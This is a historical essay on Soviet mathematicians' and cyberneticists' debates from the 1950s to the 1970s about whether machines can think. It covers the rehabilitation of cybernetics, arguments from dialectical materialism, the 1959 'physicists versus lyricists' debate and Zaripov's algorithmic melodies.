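# Soviet mathematicians and cyberneticists on whether machines can think, 1950s–1970s

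## The question, the people and the ideas they shared

From the mid-1950s to the 1970s, mathematicians, engineers and physicians in the Soviet Union argued in public about whether a machine could think, whether it could outdo the people who built it, and whether it could be dangerous. Most of them worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener had named the field in a 1948 book. Soviet newspapers and philosophers denounced cybernetics in the early 1950s, but ten years later the Academy of Sciences had a council for it, and thinking machines had become a subject of lectures, philosophy journals and science fiction.

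Three questions ran through the argument, and answering one did not settle the others. The first was whether thought can be modelled, meaning whether a machine can reproduce the operations a person goes through in calculating, translating a sentence or looking for a proof. By the late 1960s, the sceptics' case on this question had weakened. In the essay collection *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected*, Berg, Kol'man and Pekelis (1968) recalled the French physiologist Paul Cossa's 1955 claim that machines could not learn or move from the concrete to the abstract. They judged most of Cossa's denials already groundless.

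Whether a machine could surpass people was a separate question. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, whose lecture opens the collection, asked whether machines could reproduce and evolve until their descendants were markedly better than the originals, and whether they could set themselves problems that their constructors had not given them. He also raised the question of consciousness, asking whether a machine could be glad or sad, or want something.

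Kol'man, one of the editors, granted that computers can model the operations of thought but denied that they therefore think. All three editors held that a machine would still be acting on a human design even if it wrote its own program, found a shorter method than the one it started with, or built improved versions of itself. They could therefore concede a great deal about what machines can do without conceding that machines are conscious. Kolmogorov took a different view. If we define thinking by what a system does, whatever its material, then a machine that can discuss the problems of contemporary science intelligently is thinking, and there is nothing further to find out about whether it "really" thinks.

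### Six participants

Kolmogorov (1903–1987) trained at Moscow University, taught there for most of his life, and formulated the axioms that probability theory still uses. Santos Junior (2023) recounts in *Análise histórica sobre a evolução da cibernética na União Soviética (anos 1920-1970)* that Kolmogorov's early work on statistics in genetics drew him into a dispute with Trofim Lysenko, the dominant figure in Soviet biology, and that he withdrew from the subject. By the 1960s he held that a machine could simulate a human being, because a human is a material system of finite complexity, but he thought the programs of his day were far from doing so.

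Aleksei Lyapunov (1911–1973) learned mathematics from the set theorist Nikolai Luzin. He worked on computer programming in Moscow and ran a seminar on cybernetics at the university before moving to Novosibirsk. He treated computation, nervous control and heredity as branches of one mathematical subject. In 1955 he published an article with Sergei Sobolev and Anatoly Kitov. According to Santos Junior's summary, it described the theory of fast computers as a theory of self-organising logical processes similar to human thought.

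The same issue carried a second defence of cybernetics, by Ernest Kol'man (1892–1979), a Prague-born mathematician and Marxist philosopher who later became a member of the Czechoslovak Academy of Sciences. Kol'man was among the first to speak up for the new science, but he became one of the firmest opponents of the idea that its machines could be alive or think.

Aksel Berg (1893–1979) was a naval radio engineer who rose to admiral and deputy minister of defence. He chaired the Council on Cybernetics, which the Academy set up in 1959 to coordinate research. Although he was a leading promoter of the field, he signed a statement that no cyberneticist or mathematician could yet prove that an artificial thinking being was possible.

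The other two worked in Kyiv. Viktor Glushkov (1923–1982) trained as an algebraist, moved there in 1956 to run a computing laboratory and built it into the Institute of Cybernetics of the Ukrainian Academy. Peters (2012) observes in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* that Glushkov's career largely coincides with the rise and decline of Soviet cybernetics. Glushkov described a thinking system as a converter of information and came to believe that machines could surpass their makers. Nikolai Amosov (1913–2002) was a heart surgeon who also had a degree in engineering and headed a department of biological cybernetics at Glushkov's institute. He wanted to build working models of the mind from hypotheses about its structure, without waiting for physiologists to finish describing the brain.

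### The working vocabulary

Kolmogorov defined cybernetics in the 1950s as the study of how machines, living organisms and their associations receive, process and use information. This definition covers both a thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees and a body that keeps its blood at 37. Berg and colleagues cautioned that cyberneticists do not claim the two processes are the same, because they ignore the chemistry and study only how each system handles information.

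Both examples depend on feedback, in which a system measures the result of its action and uses that measurement to correct the next one. Russian physiologists had argued over the idea before it had this name. Ivan Pavlov compared the nervous system to a telephone exchange, where an operator connects an incoming call and a response goes out. Nikolai Bernstein, who studied movement, preferred to compare it to a servomechanism, a device that keeps correcting its own position. When a person reaches for a glass, the hand drifts, the eyes and muscles sense the drift, and the next part of the movement corrects for it, so the arm is not carrying out one complete order.

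An automaton is a device, real or abstract, that passes through a finite number of states according to fixed rules. A coin turnstile, for example, has two states. A coin unlocks it, and a push locks it again. Kolmogorov had much larger assemblies in mind, in which each element has only a few states and changes at each tick of a clock according to the previous states of a few other elements. No single element does anything that anyone would call intelligent, and the question was what a very large number of them could do together.

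An algorithm is a procedure that reaches its result by definite steps that require no judgement. One algorithm uses repeated division to find the largest number that divides both 48 and 18. Dividing 48 by 18 leaves a remainder of 12, dividing 18 by 12 leaves 6, and dividing 12 by 6 leaves nothing, so the answer is 6. A program is an algorithm written as instructions that a particular machine can carry out.

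In 1961 the engineer and science-fiction writer Anatoly Dneprov turned these definitions into a story, "The Game", which Kirtchik retells in *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* (2023). Fourteen hundred young mathematicians gather in a stadium and spend some hours passing one another zeros and ones according to rules given to them beforehand. Afterwards the organiser tells them that, without knowing it, they have translated a phrase from Portuguese into Russian. He concludes that even the subtlest imitation of thinking is not thinking. The story shows that the parts of a system can carry out an algorithm without understanding it. It is less clear whether the system as a whole also lacks understanding, since a person can understand Portuguese even though no single nerve cell does.

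That leaves modelling, the word on which most of the later quarrels turn. To model a system is to reproduce its organisation or behaviour in another one, and engineers had done so long before there were computers. A weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, slowed by friction c, moves according to the equation

m·x″ + c·x′ + k·x = 0,

where x is its distance from rest, x′ its speed and x″ its acceleration. The charge q in a circuit with a coil of inductance L, a resistance R and a capacitor of capacitance C obeys

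L·q″ + R·q′ + q/C = 0.

The two equations have the same form, so an engineer can study a car's suspension by measuring currents in a circuit. Berg and colleagues cited this similarity between mechanical, electrical and acoustic systems as the precedent for cybernetics, in which researchers look for a comparable similarity in control and communication.

A model can share the form of a process without carrying it out. A circuit that models bouncing does not bounce, but a machine that models addition does add. Much of the Soviet argument is about whether thinking is like bouncing or addition in this respect. However successful, modelling cannot settle this without a prior view of what thinking is.

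### What the official philosophy held

Soviet authors took that prior view from dialectical materialism, or at least had to defend it in those terms. According to this official philosophy, mind is a product of matter, but the higher forms of matter have their own laws and cannot be reduced to the lower forms.

The first half of the doctrine comes most directly from Lenin's *Materialism and Empirio-criticism* (1909). Lenin was arguing against philosophers who constructed the physical world out of sensations. He replied that the earth existed before there was any creature to sense it, so matter comes first, and thought and consciousness are late products of its development. In a later chapter he wrote that mind is the highest product of matter and a function of the human brain, a formula that Berg and his co-editors were still quoting in 1968. Yakhot's *What is Dialectical Materialism?*, a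 primer of the 1960s, made the same point with a more everyday example. A badly wounded person may faint, so consciousness must depend on what goes on in the body.

Engels was the authority on life. In *Anti-Dühring* (1877), he defined it as the mode of existence of albuminous bodies, meaning proteins, and said its essence was the constant renewal of their chemical constituents. A rock that weathers ceases to be a rock, but a protein body lasts only as long as it keeps taking in new material and shedding old. Engels specified protein because lifeless processes can also exchange matter. In the manufacture of sulphuric acid, for example, nitric oxide takes up oxygen from the air, passes it to sulphur dioxide and begins again, so in theory a minute quantity could go on working for ever. He called the definition "very inadequate" because it covered only the simplest phenomena of life.

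The second half of the doctrine rests on the idea that changes in quantity lead to changes in quality. In the unfinished *Dialectics of Nature*, Engels borrowed Hegel's example of water, which stays liquid as it warms or cools until it turns into steam or ice at a definite temperature. He found better examples in chemistry. Two oxygen atoms form ordinary oxygen, while three form ozone, which smells and reacts differently. In the paraffin series (CₙH₂ₙ₊₂), each additional CH₂ produces a different substance, and the series runs from gases to solids. Engels added that no quality changes unless matter or motion is added or removed.

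Both camps could quote all of these propositions. If mind is a function of organised matter, thinking does not require a soul. Kolmogorov argued that materialism gives no reason in principle why living and thinking beings could not be created artificially, and he connected this possibility with the natural origin of life and the material basis of consciousness. But Berg and colleagues used Lenin's words about the *human* brain to caution enthusiasts. They added that the brain is a product of social labour as well as of evolution, and that it therefore makes no sense to speak of intelligence outside society.

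Engels's definition of life raised the same problem. Read strictly, it excludes anything built of valves and transistors. But Engels also held that if chemists ever made protein artificially, it would have to show signs of life, however weak, so he did not object to artificial life as such. He also admitted that his definition was inadequate, which left room for revision, and Kolmogorov proposed a new one in 1961. Kol'man himself conceded that chemical structure could not define life. He defined it instead by functions such as growth, self-reproduction and the self-regulated exchange of matter and energy, but denied that a device which modelled those functions would be alive.

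The two sides sounded most alike when they wrote about quantity and quality. Kolmogorov wrote that a system with a great many elements, each acting in a purely "arithmetical" way, may acquire qualitatively new properties. That is hard to fault as an application of Engels. Kol'man replied that this leap to new qualities is exactly what separates the living from the non-living. He argued that higher forms keep the laws of lower ones in a subordinate role and add others, and that cybernetics deals only with the quantitative side of things, in which he included order and structure. Peters relates that a pseudonymous critic had made a harsher version of the charge in 1953, accusing cybernetics of extending the principles of computers to nature and society without regard for "their qualitative peculiarities".

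The law could not settle which of them was right. People have measured the temperature at which water changes state, but nobody had measured a comparable threshold for thought, and we cannot infer from the law whether adding elements to a computer leads towards one. In a note for the same manuscript, Engels wrote that science would one day "reduce" thought to molecular and chemical motions in the brain, and then asked whether that exhausts the essence of thought. He meant that it does not, for he had just written that the lower forms of motion which accompany a higher one never exhaust its essence. This counts against equating thought with its physical components, but it leaves open whether a machine could have the higher form as well.

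Most Soviet authors leaned towards seeing computers as tools to think with, a view that Kirtchik says supporters and critics of cybernetics came to share. She finds two arguments repeated across philosophical, scientific and popular writing: that creative work differs in kind from mechanical operations such as calculation, and that human thinking comes from the collective activity of generations and not from brain chemistry alone. Her account fits Berg and Kol'man well but fits Kolmogorov badly, and he was so prominent that the others had to answer him.

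### From the seminar to the bookshop

Scientific arguments in the USSR usually reached several audiences. Scientists first tried them out in university seminars and at meetings of the Academy. Arguments that touched on doctrine also had to be discussed in *Voprosy filosofii* (Questions of Philosophy), which had published the pseudonymous attack of 1953 and, two years later, the two articles in defence. Newspapers and popular science magazines presented the arguments to a mass readership, and the state publishing houses collected the results in books.

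Kolmogorov prepared his lecture for a seminar of researchers and graduate students at Moscow University. When it attracted a much wider public, Rychkova, a colleague from his laboratory, wrote a popular account of it. Kolmogorov endorsed the account but noted that some of the phrasing was hers. In 1968 the Academy's publishing house, Nauka, included it in a collection edited by Berg, Kol'man and Pekelis, alongside pieces by foreign cyberneticists and the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem. Kolmogorov had suggested that an intelligent being on another planet might look like a mould spread over rocks. The editors gave his text the heading "Only an Automaton? No, a Thinking Being!" and printed Kol'man's reply directly after it, under a heading to the effect that a machine cannot live and mould cannot think.

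## How cybernetics was rehabilitated, 1950–1959

In January 1950 *Time* magazine put an American computer, the Harvard Mark III, on its cover and asked whether man could build a superman. Four months later Boris Agapov, science editor of the Moscow *Literary Gazette*, published a scornful reply. He wrote that capitalists dreamed of replacing workers and soldiers, who might refuse orders, with obedient robots. Agapov had not read Wiener's *Cybernetics*. According to Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015), he knew only what was in the magazine, and possibly little more than its cover. The authorities then withdrew Wiener's book from Soviet libraries, so later critics had little to rely on except each other's writing. The psychologist Mikhail Yaroshevsky took most of his arguments from Agapov. Wiener had warned that computers would devalue the human brain in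 a society built on buying and selling, and Yaroshevsky misrepresented this warning as a proposal to exterminate most of humanity.

The fullest attack was the pseudonymous 1953 article "Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?", signed "Materialist". Pospelov and Fet (1998) reprint it in *Очерки истории информатики в России*, a collection of documents and memoirs. "Materialist" praised computers for doing a mathematician's week of work in minutes and believed that they never made mistakes, but he objected to comparing them with the brain. The London professor John Young had called the brain a giant computer with 15 billion cells, compared with 23,000 valves in the largest machine yet built. A more cautious American, Louis Ridenour, put the best computers level with the nervous system of a flatworm. "Materialist" thought both men were wrong to count parts and ignore the difference in quality. He wrote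 that people had designed the machine down to the last screw and that it could act only as they had set it.

In 1954 the *Short Philosophical Dictionary*, with a print run of 1.5 million, called cybernetics a "reactionary pseudoscience" and a form of mechanicism, the error of reducing life and society to mechanical laws. Other critics accused it of idealism, because Wiener had written that information is neither matter nor energy. The two charges fit together poorly, but dialectical materialism recognised both errors, and critics who had not read Wiener's book could make both charges.

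Krushanov (2021), in *К истории кибернетики в СССР*, doubts that Soviet philosophers ever ran a persecution of cybernetics. He argues that nobody was in a position to order a national campaign during the power struggle that followed Stalin's death in March 1953. He suspects that the new editor of *Voprosy filosofii* printed the "Materialist" article to make his mark. He also repeats a third-hand story, from an anonymous source, that the dictionary entry came from a deputy of Sergei Lebedev, the country's leading computer designer. Krushanov's argument about 1953 does not cover the attacks of 1950 to 1952, when Stalin was alive. He may still be right that there was no master plan, since the early articles look like the work of people taking hints from one another.

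### Computers without a memory

Meanwhile, the government was building computers as fast as it could. A secret decree of January 1950 set up two rival projects for large high-speed machines, one at the Academy of Sciences and one at an industrial ministry. Lebedev's group of 12 designers and 15 technicians in Kyiv finished a smaller machine, the MESM, in December 1951. It was the first working stored-program computer in continental Europe. Most of the calculations on these early machines were for nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and missile defence.

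According to Gerovitch (2001), in *'Mathematical Machines' of the Cold War*, scientists had conflicting instructions to overtake Western science and to denounce it. Computer specialists responded by separating the technology from the philosophy. They kept working on the machines and left philosophers to attack cybernetics. In a secret 1952 report, Lebedev and the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh, who led much of the military computing, dismissed comparisons between a computer and the brain as "totally absurd".

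The separation extended to vocabulary. Engineers wrote "storage" instead of "memory" and "data" instead of "information". One scientist remarked that "storage" would block Wiener's analogies while meaning the same as "memory". A colleague advised Lebedev to avoid the term "logical operations" because logic belonged to philosophy. When Claude Shannon's "Mathematical Theory of Communication" came out in Russian, the editor renamed it "The Statistical Theory of Electrical Signal Transmission". Another editor said in his preface to an American book on computing that he had cut every dubious analogy between people and machines.

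The vocabulary used to describe computers affected what people thought they were for. Gerovitch finds that specialists presented the computer as a giant calculator and played down its possible uses in biology and economics. Anyone who wanted to ask in print whether a computer could reason would first have had to make the vocabulary for that question acceptable again.

### Lyapunov's lecture of 1954

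Secrecy also helped the supporters of cybernetics, because military libraries kept the banned books. Anatoly Kitov, an artillery officer who later headed the Ministry of Defence's first computing centre, read Wiener in 1951 in the restricted collection of a design bureau. He drafted a defence of cybernetics, and Sobolev, the chief mathematician of the nuclear weapons programme, and Lyapunov joined him as authors. When they took it to *Voprosy filosofii*, the editors asked them only to get permission from the Party's Central Committee. Officials there thought the article was timely but wanted to see scientists support it.

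Kitov and Lyapunov spent about a year and a half lecturing at institutes and universities. Dmitry Pospelov, who later became a leading figure in Soviet artificial intelligence, remembered a 1954 seminar at Moscow University where philosophers and biologists argued so fiercely that the organisers stopped twice to let people settle their objections in private. A shorthand record of Lyapunov's lecture at the Academy's Energy Institute on 24 June 1954 survives and includes a section headed "Can machines think".

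Lyapunov denied that computers think. They seem to, he said, because they can do in a day what would take dozens of people several months, but a lathe also does the work of many people making screws by hand, and nobody says that it replaces the brain. When a computer does something sensible, it is because a person thought beforehand, solved the problem in principle and translated the solution into a program. He saw no difference between the computer's "intellectual activity" and that of any other machine tool.

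Lyapunov agreed with "Materialist" that the machine only carries out what people put into it, but he used this premise to defend cybernetics. If no machine thinks, then research on what machines can do does not threaten materialism, so he was free to describe tasks that went well beyond arithmetic.

One task was to check the lifts in a tall building. A row of digits records the state of all the buttons, with 1 for each button that someone has pressed and 0 for each that nobody has. For every possible row, a program can work out which electrical circuits are closed and whether that combination causes an accident. Another task was to prove theorems, which he thought only technical difficulties prevented. The axioms of Euclid's geometry are precise enough to code as numbers, and the reasoning breaks down into elementary steps, so a machine could find out whether Pythagoras' theorem follows from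 the axioms, contradicts them or is independent of them.

Lyapunov added that the same was possible in any science with clearly stated axioms. This holds for elementary geometry but not in general, because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no single procedure can decide whether any given statement follows from any given set of axioms. The comparison with the lathe is also weaker than he wanted, because someone who writes a theorem-proving program has worked out how to search for proofs but may not know whether a particular statement is true.

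By the time the institute met in November to discuss the lecture, Lyapunov was unhappy with his text and had new examples. Four young mathematicians at the Academy had written a "programming program" that turned a short description of a task into a full working program. A job that used to take a month now took three days of preparation and five minutes of machine time. Lyapunov described the computer as an auxiliary means of thinking.

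### "Basic Features of Cybernetics"

Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov published their article in *Voprosy filosofii* in August 1955. Flores (2022) prints it in English in *Soviet Cybernetics*, with a short biography of Kitov. According to the biography, Kitov had written the article long before and brought in Sobolev to give it authority. The three wanted a general theory of control. In any controlled system, they wrote, a small flow of energy that carries information directs a much larger one. A telephone call can stop a factory, and a nerve impulse can move an arm. The effect of the impulse does not depend on the energy used to send it.

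To compare such different systems they needed a common measure, and they took it from Shannon. If a message can turn out in n ways with probabilities P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ, the amount of information it gives on average is

H = −(P₁ log₂ P₁ + P₂ log₂ P₂ + … + Pₙ log₂ Pₙ).

A fair coin toss gives one unit of information, a single yes or no. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives about 0.47 units, because the result is easier to predict. If all n outcomes are equally likely, the formula reduces to log₂ n. The formula doesn't depend on what the message is made of or what it means, so it applies equally to signals in a wire or a nerve.

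The paper first compares the parts of a computer with those of the nervous system. A computer consists of relays that are either on or off, and a neuron is likewise either active or at rest. A neuron fires if enough of its neighbours have sent it impulses within a short time, and for a period afterwards nothing can excite it. Some of its connections inhibit it. The paper calls this picture very simplified. It then points out that circuits for just two operations, multiplication and an addition in which 1 + 1 = 0, are enough to build any function of yes-or-no quantities. For instance, "x or y" is x + y + xy, which comes to 1 + 1 + 1 = 1 when both are true.

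They found a second likeness in how the whole system works. A computer can choose its next step according to the result of the last one. It also stores its program as numbers in the same memory as the data, so it can calculate with its own instructions and change them. They wrote that it can work out its further program from a few initial principles. They called this a self-organising process and saw an analogy with the brain solving a logical problem. They even considered the set of commands a very primitive likeness of language.

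The passage on learning discusses Pavlov's conditioned reflex, the response a dog acquires when a bell regularly comes before food. A programmer can make a machine respond to a signal more reliably the more often it receives that signal, and forget the response if the signal stops coming. The passage describes both kinds of learning as a way of keeping statistics on the outside world. A working machine therefore includes whatever past signals have left in its storage, as well as its relays. In this example, though, the programmer chooses the signal and the response, and experience changes only how reliable the response is.

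The authors nevertheless insisted that human thought differs fundamentally from what a computer does. Machines would never replace the brain, they wrote, any more than a shovel replaces hands. They argued that the brain has vastly more connections than a computer, and that within each region these are partly random, whereas nobody could build a computer at random. The brain survives the loss of individual cells, while one bad contact among hundreds of thousands can disable a machine. The brain also goes on developing itself through creative work, which they said no machine would ever fully be able to do.

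The points about connections and reliability describe limits of 1955 equipment that better engineering could remove. The last point would rule out thinking machines for good, but the authors asserted it without argument. They also wrote that machines would take over increasingly complex processes of thought, and gave no reason why this would stop at any particular stage.

It is hard to tell how far the authors believed their remarks on qualitative difference. Pospelov read the remarks as a precaution against the charge of mechanicism, but Lyapunov had argued at length the year before, with an example of his own, that machines do not think. The remarks were probably both sincere and a precaution. The authors answered the critics of cybernetics more boldly. They called modelling the nervous system with electronics "profoundly materialistic" and wrote that some philosophers had condemned cybernetics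 without examining it. They even suggested that reactionaries abroad might have surrounded cybernetics with idealist talk to frighten Soviet scientists away from a useful field.

Readers knew that *Voprosy filosofii* did not print such views without approval. When the publishers of the *Short Philosophical Dictionary* reprinted it in 1955, they dropped the entry on cybernetics.

### Kol'man's defence

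Kol'man wrote his article in the same issue, "What Is Cybernetics?", for philosophers. The Czech version, *Co je to kybernetika* (Kolman 1956), explains that cybernetics studies processes that differ in nature but have the same quantitative form. Kol'man cited oscillations as a familiar precedent, and added that James Clerk Maxwell had worked out much of electromagnetism by comparing the field to a fluid without claiming that electricity was one. He argued that an analogy is respectable as long as we remember that the two things are different and that the comparison holds only within limits.

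Kol'man applied the rule to an English toy, an iron "mouse" in an aluminium maze with 25 cells. On its first run the mouse wandered for 120 seconds before it reached a piece of iron "bacon". On its second run it took the shortest route and arrived in 15 seconds. The makers advertised the toy to schools as a demonstration of conditioned reflexes. Kol'man found it laughable to say that the mouse, or the machine controlling it, had a reflex or a memory. He thought it perfectly reasonable to say that lasting electromagnetic connections had formed in the machine and that it therefore made no more useless movements.

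A few pages later he wrote that it was no accident that engineers called a computer's store its "memory", and that there was no better term. The two remarks are compatible if "memory" refers to a likeness in one and an identity in the other, but he gave no test for telling these apart. He came closest when he compared a machine with people who learn fifty random syllables by heart and forget them at a regular rate. A machine's memory has to keep the same characteristics over time, whereas a person finds logical connections even among nonsense syllables, which changes how he remembers and forgets them.

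Kol'man also argued from mathematics that no machine could entirely replace a mathematician. Andrei Markov, Petr Novikov and other Soviet logicians had shown that some classes of problems have no single algorithm, so each problem in them needs its own solution. Kol'man's conclusion would follow only if mathematicians could solve every problem in such a class, which the theorems do not show.

Despite these limits, he concluded that technology, which had so far extended the human hand, from the flint to the combine harvester, was now beginning to extend the brain by taking over some mental functions. He cited Marx in support, who had called machines organs of the human brain made by the human hand. Calling a machine an organ of the brain implies that it belongs to a person, and this anticipated the distinction between modelling thought and thinking that he later drew in arguing against Kolmogorov.

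### Lyapunov's programme

Lyapunov was more interested in the rules by which machines work than in what to call them. In the 1954 lecture he had described what he took to be the rational core of cybernetics, the search for a fixed set of rules that will solve every problem of a certain kind. A clever person can often solve a problem by noticing something peculiar to it, but a cyberneticist ignores such peculiarities. The rules should nearly always give a solution almost as economical as the best one for the individual case.

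This claim implies that any mental work people understand well enough to state its rules can become an algorithm. People are left to form the concepts, find the principles and ask the questions, which Lyapunov called the creative part. Whenever someone formalises a piece of creative work, it too becomes work for an algorithm, and Lyapunov named no creative work that could not be formalised.

He had begun with programming. In 1952 and 1953 he devised a way of writing a program as a formula of larger operations, instead of long columns of machine code that nobody could take in at a glance. This let mathematicians study the structure of programs. It also led to the programming programs, since a machine can write code once the rules are explicit.

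In a control system, three buttons are enough to switch on any one of eight devices, because each button is either pressed or not, which gives eight combinations. Ten buttons are enough for a thousand devices, since 2¹⁰ = 1024. Lyapunov thought that the nervous system might use combinations in the same way. Nerve fibres either conduct or do not, each cell probably has only a few states, and combinations of these states lead to the body's actions. He presented this as something to investigate, and in 1954 he refused to extend it to society. He said that people who treated a human being as an element with a fixed list of actions reached nonsensical conclusions because their premise was nonsense.

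By the 1962 Moscow conference on the philosophy of cybernetics, Lyapunov and the mathematician Sergei Yablonsky had drawn up a table of problems from biology, economics, technology and linguistics to show that the laws of control are general. Semkov (1962), in *The Philosophical Questions of Cybernetics*, also reports Lyapunov's definition of a living thing as a highly stable state of matter that maintains itself through reactions, which it produces using information coded in the states of individual molecules.

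Stability alone would not be enough, since a stone is also stable, simply because little disturbs it. An organism lasts by responding to disturbance, and its body must hold the information needed for the response. Lyapunov's main example was heredity. A molecule of DNA carries a coded record, the cell recodes it into protein, and the protein's chemical activity determines the cell's properties. This is the control principle of 1955 applied to the cell, where a few molecules direct a much larger system.

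Lyapunov's definition of life replaces the protein and exchange of materials in Engels's formula with information and self-preservation. It is only partly functional, because it still requires the information to be encoded in single molecules. A computer that stored its information in valves or magnets would not count as alive, however well it preserved itself. This suited Lyapunov, who wanted biologists to use mathematics more than he wanted to prove that machines could live.

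Lyapunov spread these ideas mostly by bringing people together. Mathematicians, physiologists, linguists and control specialists attended his seminar at Moscow University, which began in the 1954–55 academic year. Pospelov and Fet count 141 meetings up to his death in 1973, and Pospelov considered it the first truly interdisciplinary seminar in Soviet science. In 1958 Lyapunov launched the series *Problems of Cybernetics*, which ran to 41 volumes. Until he left for Novosibirsk in 1962, its contents largely followed the seminar's topics.

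### An encyclopedia entry and a council

Wiener's own book went on sale in Russian in 1958, ten years after the original, without passages that could be read as criticism of the Soviet system. In the same year Kolmogorov wrote the entry on cybernetics for a supplementary volume of the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia*. Pospelov thought the opening remarkable because Kolmogorov began by crediting an American in a work meant to display Soviet achievements. Kolmogorov attributed the definition of cybernetics to Wiener and his followers, and put its key words, "communication" and "control", in quotation marks.

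Then he turned to the dispute of the previous years over whether cybernetics had a right to exist as a separate science. He wrote that this depended on whether control in machines, organisms and their associations has enough in common to support a single theory with real content. He answered that it definitely does, but added that people had taken only the first steps towards building such a theory. Supporting a common theory of control was still far from defending the idea of thinking automata, as he would in 1961.

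Cybernetics lacked an organisation, and Berg was well placed to provide one. During the 1940s he had regularly read intelligence reports on American electronics. In 1953, as deputy minister of defence, he asked Kitov for a report on Western computing, and the ministry soon set up three computing centres. Berg left the ministry in 1957, and in 1959 the Presidium of the Academy created the Council on Cybernetics with him at its head. That same year Kitov twice wrote to Nikita Khrushchev, proposing a national network of computers for the economy and the army and criticising the Ministry of Defence. The Party expelled him and he lost his computing centre.

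The Council began a series of books, *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, in 1961 and opened a section for philosophers the following year. By then scientists could protect their work by calling it cybernetics, a word that had once been forbidden. Geneticists, whom Lysenko's followers had driven out of biology, could call their work "biological cybernetics". Physiologists who disagreed with Pavlov had "physiological cybernetics", and economists who wanted to use mathematics also had their own branch of cybernetics.

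## The "physicists versus lyricists" debate and machine creativity

In 1959, while the Academy was setting up its Council on Cybernetics, newspaper readers were arguing about whether a scientific age still needed poetry. The novelist Ilya Ehrenburg started the argument on 2 September with a long reply to a student's letter in *Komsomolskaya Pravda*, the newspaper of the Communist youth league. The student had written to him about her quarrel with an engineer who cared about nothing except physics.

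Ehrenburg feared that art would fall behind science, though he had no complaint against science itself. He worried that artists would settle for being tidy clerks or indifferent decorators when they ought to be prophets. *Проблема «двух культур»* (Voloshinov and Ignatova, 2015) quotes his argument that art is a way of knowing. Science discovers laws, he wrote, but no sociologist or psychologist can explain a person's inner life as an artist does. He also warned that technical progress combined with ignorance of social problems leads a society to decay or catastrophe. According to *The 1959 Liriki-Fiziki Debate* (Costanzo, 2006), this caused no outrage, and the editors used the article to start a public discussion.

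The first replies appeared nine days later. Most readers wanted both science and art, and one of them, E. Popova, wrote that people would need a branch of lilac even in space. Journalists repeated the phrase until it stood for everything the defenders of art wanted, though some of those defenders disliked it. The theoretical physicist Evgeny Feinberg found it sad and frightening that anyone should reduce poetry to a lilac branch, and wrote that decoration was not the reason art had existed for five thousand years.

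The engineer and cyberneticist Igor Poletaev took the other side. People now lived by reason and not by feeling, he wrote, and the age demanded the whole of a person, so nobody had time to exclaim "ah, Bach! ah, Blok!" (Alexander Blok was an early twentieth-century Symbolist poet.) Bach and Blok had become leisure, he said, the most absorbing stories now came from science and technology, and poets taught people less and less. He added that he, like Ehrenburg, regretted this. Poletaev was mostly claiming that the change had already happened, "whether we want it or not", which does not address Ehrenburg's main point, since Blok might have understood something that psychologists had missed even if hardly anyone read him.

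On 13 October *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, the writers' newspaper, printed Boris Slutsky's poem "Physicists and Lyricists", which gave the two sides their names. The lyricists were lyric poets and, by extension, everyone in the arts. Slutsky conceded defeat on their behalf. He wrote that physicists were somehow in honour and lyricists somehow out of favour, and he attributed this to a law of the world. Poets, he wrote, must have failed to discover something they should have. He described their sugary iambs as having weak wings, and greatness as retreating sedately into logarithms. He claimed to find this more interesting than insulting. The surrender does not seem entirely serious, since the poem is neatly rhymed and written in trochees rather than the iambs it gives up on.

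Ehrenburg closed the newspaper's discussion at the end of the year with a milder article. He wrote that art educates the feelings and helps people overcome indifference, and that crude utilitarianism would eventually reject science too. Voloshinov and Ignatova think this article is weaker than his first because it leaves art with a single function. They also doubt that the poets could have won. In 1958 three Soviet physicists and the poet Boris Pasternak had received Nobel Prizes. The newspapers had praised the physics award but denounced Pasternak's as sabotage, which gave writers who wanted to be prophets reason to hesitate.

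### Why a cyberneticist

Poletaev's position was so extreme that a legend grew up that the poet Mikhail Svetlov had invented him or, in another version, had written the letter for him. Poletaev (1915–1983) did exist, and Fet (2014) gives him a chapter in *Хрестоматия по истории информатики*, a reader on the history of computing. He was an army engineer in Lyapunov's circle, and in 1958 he published *Signal*, the first Soviet book on cybernetics. A colleague remembered that he knew the arts very well and played the piano and other instruments. The biologist V. A. Ratner, who met him later in Novosibirsk, treated the letter as Poletaev's own and as typical of him. Ratner used one of Poletaev's sayings, "My opinion is perpendicular to yours," as the epigraph to his memoir.

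The nuclear physicists had more prestige, but their work had no bearing on how poems are written. Cybernetics covered nerves as well as machines, so if it succeeded, mathematicians would have something to say about the inner life that Ehrenburg had reserved for artists. The science writer Daniil Danin saw that this attracted the public. He wrote that people read about cybernetics because the question of its limits excited them, not because they wanted automation at home. By the time Poletaev's letter appeared, a Soviet computer had composed some tunes.

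### Zaripov's "Ural Chants"

Rudolf Zaripov was a physicist who played the cello. In 1947, when he was 18 and preparing for a music exam, he noticed that he could use mathematical rules to describe how a melody is harmonised, and he wondered whether the melody itself obeyed rules too. Nautilus' *The Soviet Rebel of Music* (2024) relates that twelve years later he was in Moscow with access to a Ural computer, which had some 2,100 valves. He worked on cryptography by day and on music by night. In the summer of 1959 the computer produced melodies he called "Ural Chants". Two years earlier, the Americans Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson had used a computer to compose a string quartet, the *Illiac Suite*.

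Zaripov (1960) described his method in *An algorithmic description of a process of musical composition*, a four-page paper that Sobolev sponsored for the Academy's proceedings. Each phrase had to end on one of the three main notes of the scale. The melody could not contain two large intervals (fifths or sixths) in a row, or keep rising or falling for more than six notes.

Rules like these exclude the notes that Zaripov, as a musician, considered wrong, but they don't determine which of the others comes next, so the program chooses among these at random. Suppose the melody has just leapt from C up a fifth to G, and the next random number gives a drop of a sixth to B. The program discards the B because it would make a second large interval in a row, then draws again. If the new number gives a step up to A, the program keeps that note.

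Nautilus compares the result to an eerie organ version of early sacred music. In the 1970s Zaripov played radio listeners computer melodies and similar melodies by professional musicians, and the listeners often preferred the computer's. This suggests that explicit rules can capture much of what people like in a short tune. It is weaker evidence about composing in general, because the musicians had to match a simple tune and could not show what they would do with a longer piece. Most of the rules above also concern only a few neighbouring notes.

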